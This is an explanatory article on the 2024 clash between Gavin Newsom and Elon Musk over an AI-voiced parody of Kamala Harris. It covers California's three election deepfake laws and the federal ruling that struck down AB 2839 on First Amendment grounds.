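# Gavin Newsom, Elon Musk and California's 2024 election deepfake laws

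## What did Newsom and Musk say to each other, and about what?

In September 2024 Gavin Newsom, California's Democratic governor, signed three laws on deceptive digital media in elections (AB 2839, AB 2655 and AB 2355). Seven weeks earlier he had promised such a law in a public exchange with Elon Musk, the owner of the social network X (formerly Twitter). Musk had reposted a mock campaign ad that imitated the voice of Kamala Harris, then vice president and the likely Democratic candidate for president. The video's maker sued the day Newsom signed the laws. A federal judge blocked AB 2839 about two weeks later, and Newsom signed a rewritten version in September 2026.

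A deepfake is audio, an image or video that someone has digitally made or altered so that it looks or sounds like a real record of a person. The Harris video is a deepfake in the everyday sense because software produced the voice. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 2839* (2024) uses a narrower definition, which requires that the media "would falsely appear to a reasonable person" to be authentic. People disagreed from the start about whether this video met that requirement.

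### The video

Christopher Kohls, who makes political comedy as "Mr Reagan", had roughly 80,000 followers on X and 360,000 subscribers on YouTube in the summer of 2024. He posted the video on both sites on 26 July 2024, and Musk shared it the same day, according to the *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (US District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2024). That was 102 days before the election of 5 November.

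Kohls based the video on Harris's campaign launch advertisement. He kept many of its pictures and its "Harris for President" branding, replaced her voice-over with an AI-generated imitation, and added some authentic clips of her from the past, according to the Associated Press report *A parody ad shared by Elon Musk clones Kamala Harris' voice*, carried by ABC News. The imitated voice says she is the candidate because Joe Biden "finally exposed his senility at the debate". It calls her "the ultimate diversity hire" and says that anyone who criticises her is both sexist and racist. It also says that she may not know the first thing about running the country, but that she trained for four years under Biden, "the ultimate deep state puppet", a reference to officials who supposedly run the government from behind the scenes. Two specialists who examined the audio for the Associated Press confirmed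 that AI had generated much of it, and Kohls said the same in a YouTube video the following Monday. He also argued that the video was obviously a parody, with or without a label.

Kohls labelled the video a parody only in the title of his X post, "Kamala Harris Campaign Ad PARODY". The footage itself has no disclaimer, as the Daily Dot pointed out, so anyone who reposts it alone leaves out the label. Musk posted the video with only the words "This is amazing" and a laughing emoji, so people who came across it on his account, which had some 190 million followers, saw no notice that it was a joke. By X's count, his post had 130 million views by the end of the weekend. The court order gives a figure of over 100 million, taken from Kohls's complaint.

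X's policy barred "synthetic, manipulated, or out-of-context media" that could mislead people and cause harm, with an exception for memes and satire that do not cause "significant confusion about the authenticity of the media". The Council on Foreign Relations' *Deepfake of Kamala Harris Reups Questions on Tech's Self-Regulation* (2024) concluded that Musk had "ostensibly" broken his platform's policy by leaving out the label. Some contributors to Community Notes, X's feature for user corrections to misleading posts, proposed marking his post as manipulated, but no note had appeared when the Associated Press published its report. By late Sunday Musk had made clear that the video was satire by pinning Kohls's original post to his profile and making a pun to the effect that parody is not a crime.

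Whether the satire exception covered Musk's post depends on whether viewers were confused. The Associated Press found two people who disagreed about that, though neither offered a measurement. Hany Farid, a digital forensics expert at the University of California, Berkeley, thought the voice was very good but expected that most people would not believe it was Harris's. Rob Weissman, co-president of the advocacy group Public Citizen, thought most people would believe it because it played on things they had already heard about her.

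### The first exchange

Newsom responded on 28 July: "Manipulating a voice in an 'ad' like this one should be illegal ..." He attached a screenshot of a news story about Musk's repost, so he was criticising Musk's version, not Kohls's labelled original. The Washington Examiner's *Elon Musk faces off with Gavin Newsom after sharing fake Kamala Harris* has the full text of both men's posts. The copy of Newsom's post in Legal Insurrection's *California's Crackdown On AI-Generated Political Parody Is Unconstitutional, Lawsuit Says* (2024) is dated 29 July, probably because of time zones.

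Musk answered with a joke. "I checked with renowned world authority, Professor Suggon Deeznutz," he wrote, "and he said parody is legal in America." The professor is invented, and his name is a crude pun when read aloud. Some reports quoted only the end of the post. Axios' *Deepfakes' parody loophole*, for example, gives Musk's reply as "Parody is legal in America" and a shrugging emoji. This shortened version leaves out the insult and makes Musk sound as if he were only stating a legal position.

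Newsom and Musk were arguing about slightly different things. Newsom objected to manipulating a voice in a campaign "ad". He put the word in quotation marks, which suggests he knew it wasn't a real one. He didn't mention satire or whether anyone had been fooled. Musk assumed the video was parody and appealed to the protection parody enjoys. Both could be right, since a parody can contain a manipulated voice. Neither mentioned that Musk's post lacked a label, which made it different from Kohls's.

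Musk appealed to the First Amendment to the US Constitution, which bars government, including state government, from abridging freedom of speech. Courts have long held that it protects mockery of politicians. It doesn't bind private companies, so X could remove the video under its own rules, but California would need a very good reason to ban it.

Musk had posted the video and also owned the service that carried it. Section 230, a 1996 federal law, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. A state that tries to hold a platform responsible for a video like this one therefore has to contend with that law as well as the First Amendment.

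The Harris campaign did not address the legal question. Its spokeswoman, Mia Ehrenberg, said that Americans wanted the freedom, opportunity and security Harris was offering, not "the fake, manipulated lies of Elon Musk and Donald Trump". Musk had endorsed Trump, the Republican candidate, earlier that month. Other Democrats wanted rules, including Representative Barbara Lee of California, who told reporters that the video showed the need for "regulatory guardrails" on AI, according to The Hill.

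Musk found some support among people who could not stand him. Gizmodo's *Elon Musk Posts AI-Generated Propaganda in Push to Get Trump Elected* accuses him of trying to help elect a fascist, but concedes, "As horrible as Musk is, he's right in this very specific case." It argues that not even Musk's most credulous fans could have taken the words for Harris's own, and that a free society needs room for videos that make fun of elected officials. It draws the line at a robocall from earlier in 2024, in which a fake Biden voice told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the primary. That seems a sensible place to draw a line, but Gizmodo's defense of Musk assumes that Farid was right about what viewers believed, and it is a good deal weaker if Weissman was right.

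### The bill was already there

Newsom could promise to sign a bill within weeks because one was already well advanced in the legislature. Assemblymember Gail Pellerin, a Democrat from Santa Cruz, introduced AB 2839 on 15 February 2024, more than five months before Kohls posted his video. The Assembly passed it on 22 May by 59 votes to 4, according to the bill history in Plural Policy's *AB 2839* (2024). A March fact sheet from the Office of Assemblymember Gail Pellerin (2024) illustrates her concerns with examples such as an artificial robocall in the governor's voice that sends millions of Californians to the wrong voting site. AB 2655 and AB 2355 were also advancing, and all three bills were scheduled for a hearing on 2 July, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2839* (2024), *AB 2655* (2024) and *AB 2355* (2024).

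Newsom had already signed a law against election deepfakes in 2019, and Fortune (2024) counted 20 other states with laws on the subject by the time he signed the new ones. But the 2019 law applied only in the last 60 days before an election, and Musk posted the Harris video 102 days before the 2024 election. AB 2839 would extend the period to 120 days, a change that was in the bill before the video appeared.

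The video did not produce the law, though people often say it did. Fox Business' *Newsom signs election 'deepfake' ban, Musk claps back resharing AI-altered video* says the video "triggered" Newsom to enact the legislation. Even the federal court wrote that the legislature enacted AB 2839 "in response to" Kohls's videos and other deepfakes.

Still, the claim has some basis, because the bill changed after Newsom's post. The draft current on 28 July was the California Legislature's version of 3 July. It exempted satire and parody without conditions, did not name the internet among the channels it covered, and would not have taken effect before the election. A bill in that form would have done little about Kohls's video. Senators amended it on 15 and 23 August so that it exempted parody only if it had a prescribed label, named the internet, and took effect at once. The Senate passed the amended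 bill on 29 August by 32 votes to 5, and the Assembly agreed the next day. Lawyers challenging the law later argued, in Alliance Defending Freedom's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment Against AB 2839* (2025), that the legislature had taken "its cue from Governor Newsom". They had a case to win, and the order of events cannot prove a motive, but the changes closely match what the July draft would have missed.

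### The second exchange

Newsom signed all three bills on 17 September 2024, on stage in San Francisco, while talking with Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, at its annual conference. The audience applauded loudly, according to the Associated Press report *California governor signs laws to crack down on election deepfakes* (ABC News, 2024). Newsom told Benioff that it didn't matter to him who the victim was: "I could care less if it was Harris or Trump." He said the video "was just wrong on every level".

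In his official statement, published in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs bills to combat deepfake election content* (2024), Newsom spoke more broadly about election integrity and public trust in a "fraught political climate", and mentioned neither Harris nor Musk. He was far less careful on his own X account, where he reposted his July message and wrote above it, "I just signed a bill to make this illegal in the state of California." He added that people could no longer knowingly distribute election communications with materially deceptive content, including deepfakes.

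Musk reshared the video. "The governor of California just made this parody video illegal," he wrote, "in violation of the Constitution of the United States." He encouraged his followers, who numbered 198 million at the time, to spread it, writing, "Would be a shame if it went viral." In another post, which the Washington Examiner (2024) reproduced, he said Newsom had signed "a LAW to make parody illegal, based on this video". He pointed out that "The post says 'PARODY' in all caps!" and asked whether Newsom meant to throw the comedy show *Saturday Night Live* in jail.

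Much of this was wrong or exaggerated. The capitals were in Kohls's post, not Musk's July post. AB 2839 provides for civil lawsuits, so nobody risked jail under it. It also didn't outlaw parody but, as the Washington Examiner noted, required a label. But Musk's claim that the law made this video illegal came from Newsom, who had just said so publicly without mentioning labels. Techdirt, a technology blog whose writer thought the video "very, very stupid", saw Newsom's post as a blunder because announcing that he had signed a bill against a particular piece of political content gave his opponents their First Amendment case.

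The governor's office spoke in general terms on its own account, saying that California was standing up to "harmful deepfakes in political ads and other online content". Newsom himself responded to the parody charge a few days later, saying that Musk had "missed the punchline". "Parody is still alive and well in California," he continued, contrasting it with deepfakes and the manipulation of elections. The only source here for his words is Benzinga's *Elon Musk Reacts After Cathie Wood Labels Gavin Newsom's Threat To Sue* (2024), which the financial news site produced partly with software, so the exact wording is somewhat uncertain. Newsom's distinction works for a sketch with an actor, but it is less helpful for a deepfake video that its maker insists is a parody.

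Newsom's remarks, as quoted by Benzinga, contain no threat to sue, despite the article's headline. Asked whether he would take legal action against Musk, Newsom replied that the law allowed many people to seek an injunction, a court order to stop the distribution, and that he had only just signed it. Musk responded, "Amazing." When the investor Cathie Wood shared the video and called the law unconstitutional, Musk agreed, "Very much so, but that didn't stop them."

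## What did the three laws require, when did they take effect, and how were they justified?

### The law California already had

California had regulated election deepfakes for almost five years when Newsom signed the 2024 laws. *AB 730* (2019), by Assemblymember Marc Berman, prohibits distributing materially deceptive audio or video of a candidate in the 60 days before an election in which that candidate is on the ballot. The ban applies only if the distributor acts with actual malice, which means knowing that the material is false or recklessly disregarding whether it is, and intends to injure the candidate's reputation or to deceive someone into voting for or against the candidate. Only the candidate whose voice or likeness appears can sue.

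The 2019 law exempts satire and parody without conditions. Anyone else can avoid liability by adding the words "This video has been manipulated" to the footage.

The 2019 law was due to expire at the start of 2023, but in 2022 the legislature extended it to 1 January 2027. The Assembly Elections Committee's April 2024 analysis of AB 2839 lists gaps in the law. For instance, a campaign could digitally enlarge the crowd at a rally, because the fake would not misrepresent the candidate's own appearance, speech or conduct. The law also generally doesn't cover doctored media about ballot measures or the voting process. Pellerin chaired the committee that wrote this analysis of her own bill, but the text of the 2019 law confirms these gaps. In 2024 the legislature kept the 2019 law and added broader ones.

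### AB 2839: anyone who spreads a deepfake

AB 2839 applies to any "person, committee, or other entity". Under its enacted text, nobody may knowingly and with malice distribute an ad or other election communication containing materially deceptive content about any of these subjects:

- a candidate for office in California, or for president or vice president on the California ballot, shown doing or saying something they did not, if this is reasonably likely to harm a candidate's reputation or electoral prospects
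- an elections official, if the fake is reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in an election result
- an elected official, if the fake is reasonably likely to do either kind of harm
- a voting machine, ballot, polling place or other election equipment, if the fake is reasonably likely to falsely undermine confidence in a result

"Malice" in AB 2839 requires only knowledge or recklessness, not ill will. The 2019 law uses the same standard for "actual malice", but it also requires an intent to hurt a candidate or deceive a voter, which AB 2839 does not. "Election communication" is also a broad term, covering any public communication about a candidate, a ballot measure, voting or the vote count, including unpaid social media posts.

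The prohibition starts 120 days before any election in California, which was 8 July for the 2024 general election. It normally ends on election day, but for fakes of elections officials and voting equipment it continues for another 60 days, when the count and result may still be in dispute.

A much larger group can sue than under the 2019 law. It includes candidates and committees in the election, elections officials, and any "recipient", meaning anyone who saw or heard the material. They can ask for an injunction, damages or both, and courts must give these cases priority. The plaintiff must prove the violation by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than in most civil cases. A winning plaintiff also recovers legal fees.

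AB 2839 worked through the civil courts and created no crime or fine. At the signing, Newsom told his audience, "That is now injunctive relief if you do any of those 'deepfake' election misrepresentations", according to *Gavin Newsom chuckles as he signs bills restricting AI use*, an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze. He didn't mention that the law also allowed damages, which might worry a comedian more than an injunction.

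AB 2839 does not make online services liable, so nobody could use it to sue X for carrying a video. News publications are exempt if they clearly state that the material is not authentic, and broadcasters have a similar exemption for news coverage. Broadcasters are also exempt for paid ads if they have given the buyer rules consistent with the law, or if federal law requires them to air the ad. Minor edits, such as changing a picture's brightness, do not count as deceptive.

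AB 2839 was an urgency statute, so it took effect on 17 September 2024, the day Newsom signed it. The other two laws had no urgency clause and could not take effect until 1 January 2025. The law firm Skadden noted in *California Enacts New Laws to Combat AI-Generated Deceptive Election Content* (2024) that only AB 2839 would be in effect for the presidential election.

### The case for urgency

The legislature justified the hurry in the law itself. "California is entering its first-ever artificial intelligence (AI) election," it wrote, and voters "will not know what images, audio, or video they can trust". It gave three examples of what a bad actor could now fake in a few clicks: a picture of a candidate taking a bribe, a video of an elections official saying that voting machines are insecure, and the robocall described in Pellerin's fact sheet, which used the governor's voice.

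"First-ever" is more a slogan than a finding. The technology had certainly become cheaper and better, but the legislature had already been worried enough about deepfakes to pass a law in 2019. None of the incidents Pellerin cited to the Assembly committee came from a California contest. They were deepfakes in Bangladesh's elections, fake audio about vote-rigging in Slovakia, ads against Trump by Ron DeSantis's presidential campaign and its supporters, and the fake Biden robocall in New Hampshire. These incidents are decent evidence that people would use the tools in elections, but they show little about how often voters believed the fakes.

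The robocall in the governor's voice is also an odd example, because California already prohibited false information about where to vote, according to the same committee analysis. AB 2839 would also require a plaintiff to show that the call was likely to hurt a candidate or falsely undermine confidence in the result.

The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 2839 was more careful. It explained that recordings have long been powerful evidence of what happened, partly because fakes used to be fairly easy to detect. Generative AI makes convincing fakes cheap to produce and lets people dismiss genuine recordings as fake, a problem known as the "liar's dividend". The League of Women Voters of California and the California Broadcasters Association supported the bill. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and the Motion Picture Association opposed it.

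The legislature also declared that the law was "narrowly tailored" to advance a "compelling interest" in free and fair elections. Those phrases come from strict scrutiny, the hardest constitutional test, and using them is not enough for a law to pass it.

### When parody lost its automatic exemption

In April 2024, AB 2839 already exempted satire and parody outright, and the amendments of 15 August, which mainly concerned broadcasters, kept that exemption. Successive versions of the bill, matched with Plural Policy's dated history, show that on 23 August senators limited the exemption to labelled satire and parody and added a rule against reposting parody without its label. These changes came 26 days after Newsom's post about the Harris video and six days before the Senate's final vote.

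The parody label has fixed wording, which for a video is "This video has been manipulated for purposes of satire or parody." It has to stay on screen for the whole video, in easily readable letters no smaller than the largest other text in the picture. A parody of a campaign ad that ends with the candidate's name in large letters would therefore need a label that size throughout. In audio, a speaker has to read the label at the beginning and end, and at least every two minutes in a longer recording.

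The Office of Assemblymember Pellerin's *Governor Signs AB 2839* (2024) describes the rule as requiring parody deepfakes to be "clearly labeled as digitally manipulated". This sounds much milder than the actual rule, under which a creator who clearly labels a joke by writing "PARODY" in the post's title still does not comply.

The legislature gave no separate reason for labelling parody. It found that labels give consumers "factual information about the inauthenticity" of media and so prevent deception. Pellerin had proposed that wording by April, when the bill required labels only on deepfakes that candidates made of themselves. Although the finding wasn't written with parody in mind, it may be a fair reason for labelling parody too.

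### AB 2655: large platforms

Berman also wrote AB 2655, the California Legislature's *Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024* (2024). Unlike AB 2839, it puts duties on the companies that carry deepfakes. It covers websites and apps, including social networks, video-sharing services, advertising networks and search engines, that had at least one million California users in the preceding 12 months.

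These platforms must give California residents an easy way to report election deepfakes, and must respond to each report within 36 hours. If the reported material meets the conditions for removal, the platform must take it down within 72 hours of the report. The removal requirement covers harmful fakes of candidates, elections officials and elected officials posted in the 120 days before an election, or up to 60 days afterwards if they concern elections officials. It applies only if the platform knows that the material meets the conditions, or recklessly disregards whether it does. The law defines "candidate" more narrowly than AB 2839 does, covering people running for president, vice president, Congress, the state legislature and statewide office, but not for city council.

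Other deceptive election material must carry a label saying that it "has been manipulated and is not authentic", also within 72 hours of a report. This includes fakes of voting machines, and fakes of candidates from before the 120-day period. The labelling duty begins six months before an election.

Under the bill's operative sections, a platform's duty to remove content begins when someone reports it. After removing a deepfake, the platform must also use "state-of-the-art techniques" to find and remove copies. These sections don't require platforms to screen every post in advance, although the official summary at the top of the bill says that platforms must "block the posting" of deceptive content, a phrase The Blaze repeated.

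Ordinary users can report a deepfake but cannot sue over it. A candidate, elected official or elections official can go to court if the platform doesn't answer their report in time or if they disagree with its decision. The attorney general, district attorneys and city attorneys can sue too. All of them can get only a court order requiring the platform to comply, not damages.

AB 2655 exempts satire and parody outright. Common Cause, an advocacy group that supported the bill, said its definition of deceptive content also excludes obvious fakes and jokes, since they would not deceive a reasonable person. Newsom signed AB 2655 and AB 2839 on the same day, but they treated parody differently. A platform could leave an unlabelled parody online under AB 2655, while the person who posted it could be sued under AB 2839.

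The findings in AB 2655, which regulates platforms, are nearly the same as those in AB 2839, but they add that fakes "can spread to millions of Californians in seconds". Berman called the law "a first-in-the-nation solution" in the statement from the governor's office. It took effect too late to apply to the 2024 election, which the legislature had described as the emergency.

### AB 2355: campaign committees

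AB 2355, by Assemblymember Wendy Carrillo, is the mildest of the three laws. It requires a disclosure rather than banning content, and it applies only to committees, the legal term for people and groups that raise or spend more than set amounts on campaigns. A committee that creates, or is the first to publish or distribute, a political ad made or substantially altered with AI must include the notice "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence."

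As enacted, AB 2355 requires the notice when an ad contains media made entirely with AI that would look or sound authentic to a reasonable person. It also requires the notice when AI has altered media so much that a reasonable person would understand it in a fundamentally different way from the original. Cropping, resizing and colour changes don't count. The requirement applies all year and has no exemption for satire.

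The notice is also much less burdensome than the parody label. In a video ad by an outside group, it has to appear for five seconds if the ad lasts 30 seconds or less, and for ten seconds if the ad is longer. It goes at the bottom of the screen with the disclosures about who paid.

The Fair Political Practices Commission, the state agency that enforces California's campaign finance rules, can go to court to make a committee comply or seek a penalty of up to $5,000 per violation. A violation is not a misdemeanour. Carrillo justified the law by saying that voters must know when a campaign uses AI to create misleading content. She said California was the first state to include AI in its campaign transparency rules. The Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of AB 2355 opens with a warning the committee also gave for AB 2839, that recordings are losing their value as evidence.

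| | AB 730 (2019) | AB 2839 | AB 2655 | AB 2355 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Who must comply** | Anyone | Anyone, but not online services | Platforms with at least 1 million California users | Campaign committees |
| **Main rule** | No unlabelled deceptive media of candidates | No deceptive media of candidates, officials or voting equipment | Remove or label reported content | Put a notice on AI-made ads |
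| **When** | 60 days before an election | 120 days before; sometimes 60 days after | Removal from 120 days before, labels from six months before; sometimes 60 days after | All year |
| **Who can enforce it** | The candidate shown | Any recipient, candidates, committees, elections officials | Candidates, officials, public lawyers | Fair Political Practices Commission |
| **Remedy** | Court order, damages | Court order, damages | Court order | Court order, up to $5,000 per violation |
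| **Satire and parody** | Exempt | Exempt only with the parody label | Exempt | No exemption |
| **Start** | January 2020 | 17 September 2024 | 1 January 2025 | 1 January 2025 |

### AB 2839 and the Harris video

Kohls and Musk both posted the Harris video 53 days before AB 2839 existed. Nothing in the law makes it apply to earlier posts. When Newsom wrote that he had made "this" illegal, he could at most have meant spreading the video from then on. (Whether leaving an old post online counts as distributing it is unclear, because the law does not define "distribute".)

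Suppose Kohls had uploaded the video again on 18 September with the same title. Most of the law's conditions are easy to check. The election was 48 days away. A public post about a presidential candidate is an election communication. Harris was on the California ballot, and the video has her saying things she never said. If viewers believed that she had called herself "the ultimate diversity hire", the video would be reasonably likely to harm her reputation.

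The malice requirement does very little to protect parodists, because they know that the words they attribute to a politician are invented. Kohls made the video, so he knew that the voice was fake. The US District Court for the Eastern District of California, citing his own complaint, described his videos as containing "demonstrably false information".

Farid and Weissman disagreed on the remaining question, whether the video would falsely appear authentic to a reasonable person. If it wouldn't, it isn't materially deceptive content, so AB 2839 doesn't apply and Kohls needs no label. If it would, the satire exemption protects him only if he used the parody label, and he didn't, because "PARODY" in the title of a post does not comply. The label therefore matters only for parody that could fool a reasonable person, but a creator has to guess in advance whether a court will think his could,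 and any viewer can sue him if he guesses wrong.

If AB 2839 had been in force in July, Musk's post would have been an easier target than Kohls's, because it lacked even the title Kohls had used to warn viewers that the video was parody. The law also forbids knowingly republishing parody without a required label, so the fact that someone else made the video would not have helped Musk.

Musk reshared the video on 17 September, after Newsom had signed AB 2839, which took effect that day. The law came too late for the earlier post Newsom had complained about, but it could apply to this one. Musk called the video "this parody video" in the new post, which would not have qualified for the exemption because those words are not the parody label. But they made the post less likely to mislead anyone, so a plaintiff would have found it harder to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that a reasonable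 person would take the video for a real Harris ad.

Owning X would not have protected Musk from AB 2839, because the law exempts online services but not the people who post on them. He would have had a federal defence, though, because Section 230 covers users as well as online services when they pass on what someone else provided. Kohls, the comedian whose video Musk had made famous, could not have used that defence for his own work, so he was more exposed to AB 2839 than Musk was.

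## Was Musk right that the law protects parody?

The federal judge who heard the challenge to California's laws agreed with Musk that the First Amendment protects parody, including parody that uses a cloned voice. He went further than Musk and found all of AB 2839 unconstitutional, even the parts unrelated to parody.

Kohls filed *Kohls v. Bonta* on 17 September 2024, the day Newsom signed the laws, against Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, and Shirley Weber, its secretary of state. It later became one of four joined lawsuits before Judge John Mendez in Sacramento. The Babylon Bee, a satirical website, and Kelly Chang Rickert, a California lawyer who blogs about politics, challenged both AB 2839 and AB 2655. X and the video platform Rumble challenged only AB 2655. According to Alliance Defending Freedom, which represented Rickert and the Babylon Bee, Rickert discovered Kohls's video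 through Newsom's post about having made it illegal. She wanted to repost the video but held back because of AB 2839.

### The first injunction

The US District Court for the Eastern District of California blocked nearly all of AB 2839 on 2 October 2024, 15 days after it took effect. The order was a preliminary injunction, so Mendez had to decide only whether Kohls would probably win, and he ruled without a hearing.

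AB 2839 regulates speech based on its content, so Mendez applied strict scrutiny. He accepted that California has a valid interest in honest elections, but wrote that "most of AB 2839 acts as a hammer instead of a scalpel". He thought the state had less restrictive ways to protect elections. People can answer a false video with true information, and anyone the video injures can already sue for defamation, copyright infringement or invasion of privacy.

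Some of Mendez's reasoning is weaker. He cited *New York Times v. Sullivan*, the Supreme Court's 1964 libel decision, for the principle that even deliberate lies about the government are protected speech. But *Sullivan* also lets an official win damages for a deliberate lie about himself, and AB 2839 was mostly about fakes of individual people. Mendez also worried that AB 2839 might apply to AI-generated estimates of voter turnout. It is hard to see how, since a turnout figure doesn't depict a candidate, an official or a voting machine.

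Musk had a stronger case against the parody label. Lettering of the required size would have filled the whole frame of Kohls's video. Mendez let only the rule for audio recordings stand, because he thought its spoken notice was reasonable. He added that labelling requirements, "if narrowly tailored enough, could pass constitutional muster".

### A law about some lies and not others

Both sides then asked for summary judgment, a final decision without a trial. Mendez ruled for Kohls, the Babylon Bee and Rickert on 29 August 2025 in the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment (AB 2839)* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025).

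California agreed that AB 2839 was content-based and that strict scrutiny applied. Mendez found that it also discriminated by viewpoint, because it banned fakes that harm a candidate but allowed fakes that flatter one. The plaintiffs gave the example that memes of Trump praying were legal but memes of Harris in a communist uniform were not. AB 2839 also treated speakers differently. A broadcaster could show a deepfake in its news coverage with a disclaimer in its own words, and a candidate could post a labelled fake of himself for any purpose. Kohls could post a deepfake only if it was satire or parody and had the state's label.

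The finding about viewpoint hurt California's case most. A court normally strikes down a whole speech law only if its unconstitutional uses substantially outweigh its constitutional ones. California argued that most uses of AB 2839 would not involve satire, and gave examples such as fakes made by foreign governments or meant to trick people out of voting. Mendez replied that permissible uses cannot save a law that discriminates by viewpoint, because every use of such a law discriminates.

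One objection is that defamation law is just as one-sided, since nobody can sue over a lie that makes him look good. The plaintiffs answered by citing *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul*, in which the Supreme Court explained that a government may outlaw libel but may not outlaw only the libel that criticises the government. AB 2839 does look more like the second kind of law, because it protected candidates and officials but not celebrities or private citizens. But if Mendez is right, almost any law aimed specifically at harmful election deepfakes risks being struck down, even if it carefully exempts comedy.

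California also compared AB 2839 to laws against defamation and fraud, which the First Amendment permits. It argued that a damaging fake of a candidate resembles defamation and that fooling a voter resembles fraud. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the leading case on lies, the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming to have won the Medal of Honor. The Court refused to treat lies in general as unprotected, but it left room for laws against lies that cause a legally recognised harm or benefit the liar. The federal appeals court for California later relied on that exception to uphold parts of an Idaho law, including a ban on obtaining a farm's records by lying.

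Mendez thought AB 2839 went well beyond defamation and fraud law. Defamation law protects a person's reputation, but AB 2839 also protected a candidate's "electoral prospects". A fraud claim requires someone to have relied on the lie and been harmed by it, whereas AB 2839 required only that harm be reasonably likely. Above all, only the person defamed can sue for defamation, but anyone who saw a deepfake could sue under AB 2839. Mendez wrote that this allowed almost anyone to "act as a censorship czar".

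California was right that its malice requirement matched the one in defamation cases about public figures, though that does little for parodists.

### California's evidence

A law can survive strict scrutiny if it serves a compelling interest by the least restrictive means. California won the argument that its interest was compelling. The Attorney General of California's *Opposition to Plaintiff's Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2024) and *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2025) both begin their case with the fake Biden robocall. A political consultant had paid for the call, which reached thousands of New Hampshire voters from a number that appeared to belong to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

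The state's expert witness cited research suggesting that political deepfakes can confuse people, make them distrust election results and discourage them from voting. He reported that fakes often spread faster than the truth, sometimes through private groups and encrypted messages that officials cannot see. He also called them "sticky", meaning they keep influencing people who know they are fake. The state also cited a database that listed 114 political deepfakes in January 2024 and close to 1,000 by March 2025.

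Mendez accepted that deepfakes threaten elections and that California has a compelling interest in dealing with them. There is better evidence of how common deepfakes are than of how many people believe them. To show that a fake video of Biden announcing a third world war had confused people, the state cited "at least one viewer" who had asked whether it was real. If deepfakes influence even people who know they are fake, the label AB 2839 requires on parody can't do much good. In its 2025 brief, the state argued both that labelling cannot undo the harm of a deepfake and that a label on parody is critical.

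California lost because Mendez thought it had less restrictive options. He said it could have prohibited only lies about when, where and how to vote, or only false speech that actually interferes with voting. It could also have let only the candidates who were harmed sue, or paid for public education about AI. Even the plaintiffs conceded that California could probably ban a fake robocall from the governor about a changed voting site, if it could show that voters had relied on the call. The robocall example is therefore a good reason to have some law, but not one as broad as AB 2839.

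The state had a better reply about fakes of voting machines and election officials, because a defamation suit is little use against a video that makes people doubt the count without harming any candidate's reputation. But that reply supports only some of the law's provisions, and Mendez found none he could uphold.

### Would a Community Note have done the job?

Mendez also relied on the plaintiffs' expert, who described Community Notes and Grok, the AI chatbot on X, as "scalable solutions" already in use. Mendez concluded that California had no substantial evidence that such alternatives would not work.

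The Harris video poses a problem for this argument. Three days after Musk posted it on his own platform, the post had some 130 million views and still no note. Mendez did not discuss this, and California did not raise it in its March 2025 brief, although the post made the case famous.

One missing note doesn't prove that the system fails in general. Perhaps contributors thought a joke needed no correction, and the tools may have improved by 2025. Other people did respond to the video, including several news outlets that published fact-checks, but there is no measure of how many of Musk's viewers saw them. Under strict scrutiny, this uncertainty hurts the government, which has to prove that the alternatives would fail. Mendez could reasonably find that California had not proved this, even though the evidence that Community Notes would have worked here is thin.

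### Did the law cover obvious jokes?

California's best argument against Kohls was that AB 2839 never applied to obvious parody. No reasonable person would mistake a *Saturday Night Live* sketch, or a video of Trump's face on Superman's body, for an authentic recording. Courts apply a similar test in defamation cases, where a plaintiff can't win just because a few readers took a joke literally. On this view, the label was only a precaution for borderline cases.

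Mendez rejected this argument too quickly. He wrote that content need only "falsely appear . . . authentic" in some respect to break the law. The ellipsis omits several words, including "to a reasonable person", on which California's whole argument depended. He also pointed out, correctly, that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' satire for the real thing. Trump once shared a Babylon Bee article about Twitter shutting down its entire network to protect Biden, apparently believing it, and USA Today consulted 15 sources before concluding that "Ninth Circuit Court Overturns Death of Ruth Bader Ginsburg" was satire. But this shows only that some people don't recognize satire, which California had never denied.

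The state made its case much harder to argue by changing its account of the Harris video. In September 2024 it told the court that a voter who came across the video through Musk's post could have thought it was real. This was a good argument for putting a label in the footage itself, where it would have survived Musk's repost. In March 2025 California's attorney general repeated the argument about Musk's post but no longer claimed that a voter could have believed the video. At the hearing on 5 August 2025, the state's lawyer took no position when asked whether AB 2839 covered the video, although Newsom had announced almost 11 months earlier that he had just made it illegal.

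California's change is understandable, because it needed the video to be believable to justify the label and unbelievable to show that parody was safe. The plaintiffs also had a problem. They argued that AB 2839 covered the video because it seemed authentic, but also that any average viewer would see it was a joke.

Mendez used California's 2024 statement against the state, but his quotation omits the reference to Musk's post. Without those words, California seems to have said that anyone who encountered the video might believe it, when it was talking about people who saw the video without Kohls's title. The plaintiffs' brief omits the same words from the quotation.

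He then held that AB 2839 was also unconstitutionally vague. Whether a fake harms a candidate's prospects depends on who is watching. A fake video of a candidate calling for open borders might please her supporters and infuriate everyone else. Mendez added that if the state could not say whether the law covered the video that started the case, the law's scope was too uncertain. This doesn't fit well with his finding, a few pages earlier, that the plaintiffs' unlabelled AI ads, including Kohls's parody of Harris, would violate the law. Still, the attorney general's office would not say whether the video was covered after nearly a year of litigation, so it is hard to expect a comedian to know.

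### Why the label would "kill the joke"

The label requirement failed partly because of the label's size. Mendez noted that the appeals court had rejected a San Francisco rule that would have required a warning to fill 20% of an advertisement, while California's parody label could fill an entire video. He also objected to forcing satirists to use a label at all, writing that a mandatory disclaimer would "kill the joke".

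California replied that a label should do parody little harm, because parody works only if people realise that it is parody. That is true of some jokes but not all. The Babylon Bee made a fake ad in which Newsom endorses Harris while pictures of streets full of rubbish appear on screen. He assures viewers that his message is "100% real" and made without any AI. The joke depends on the ad appearing serious, so a permanent notice across the screen would ruin it.

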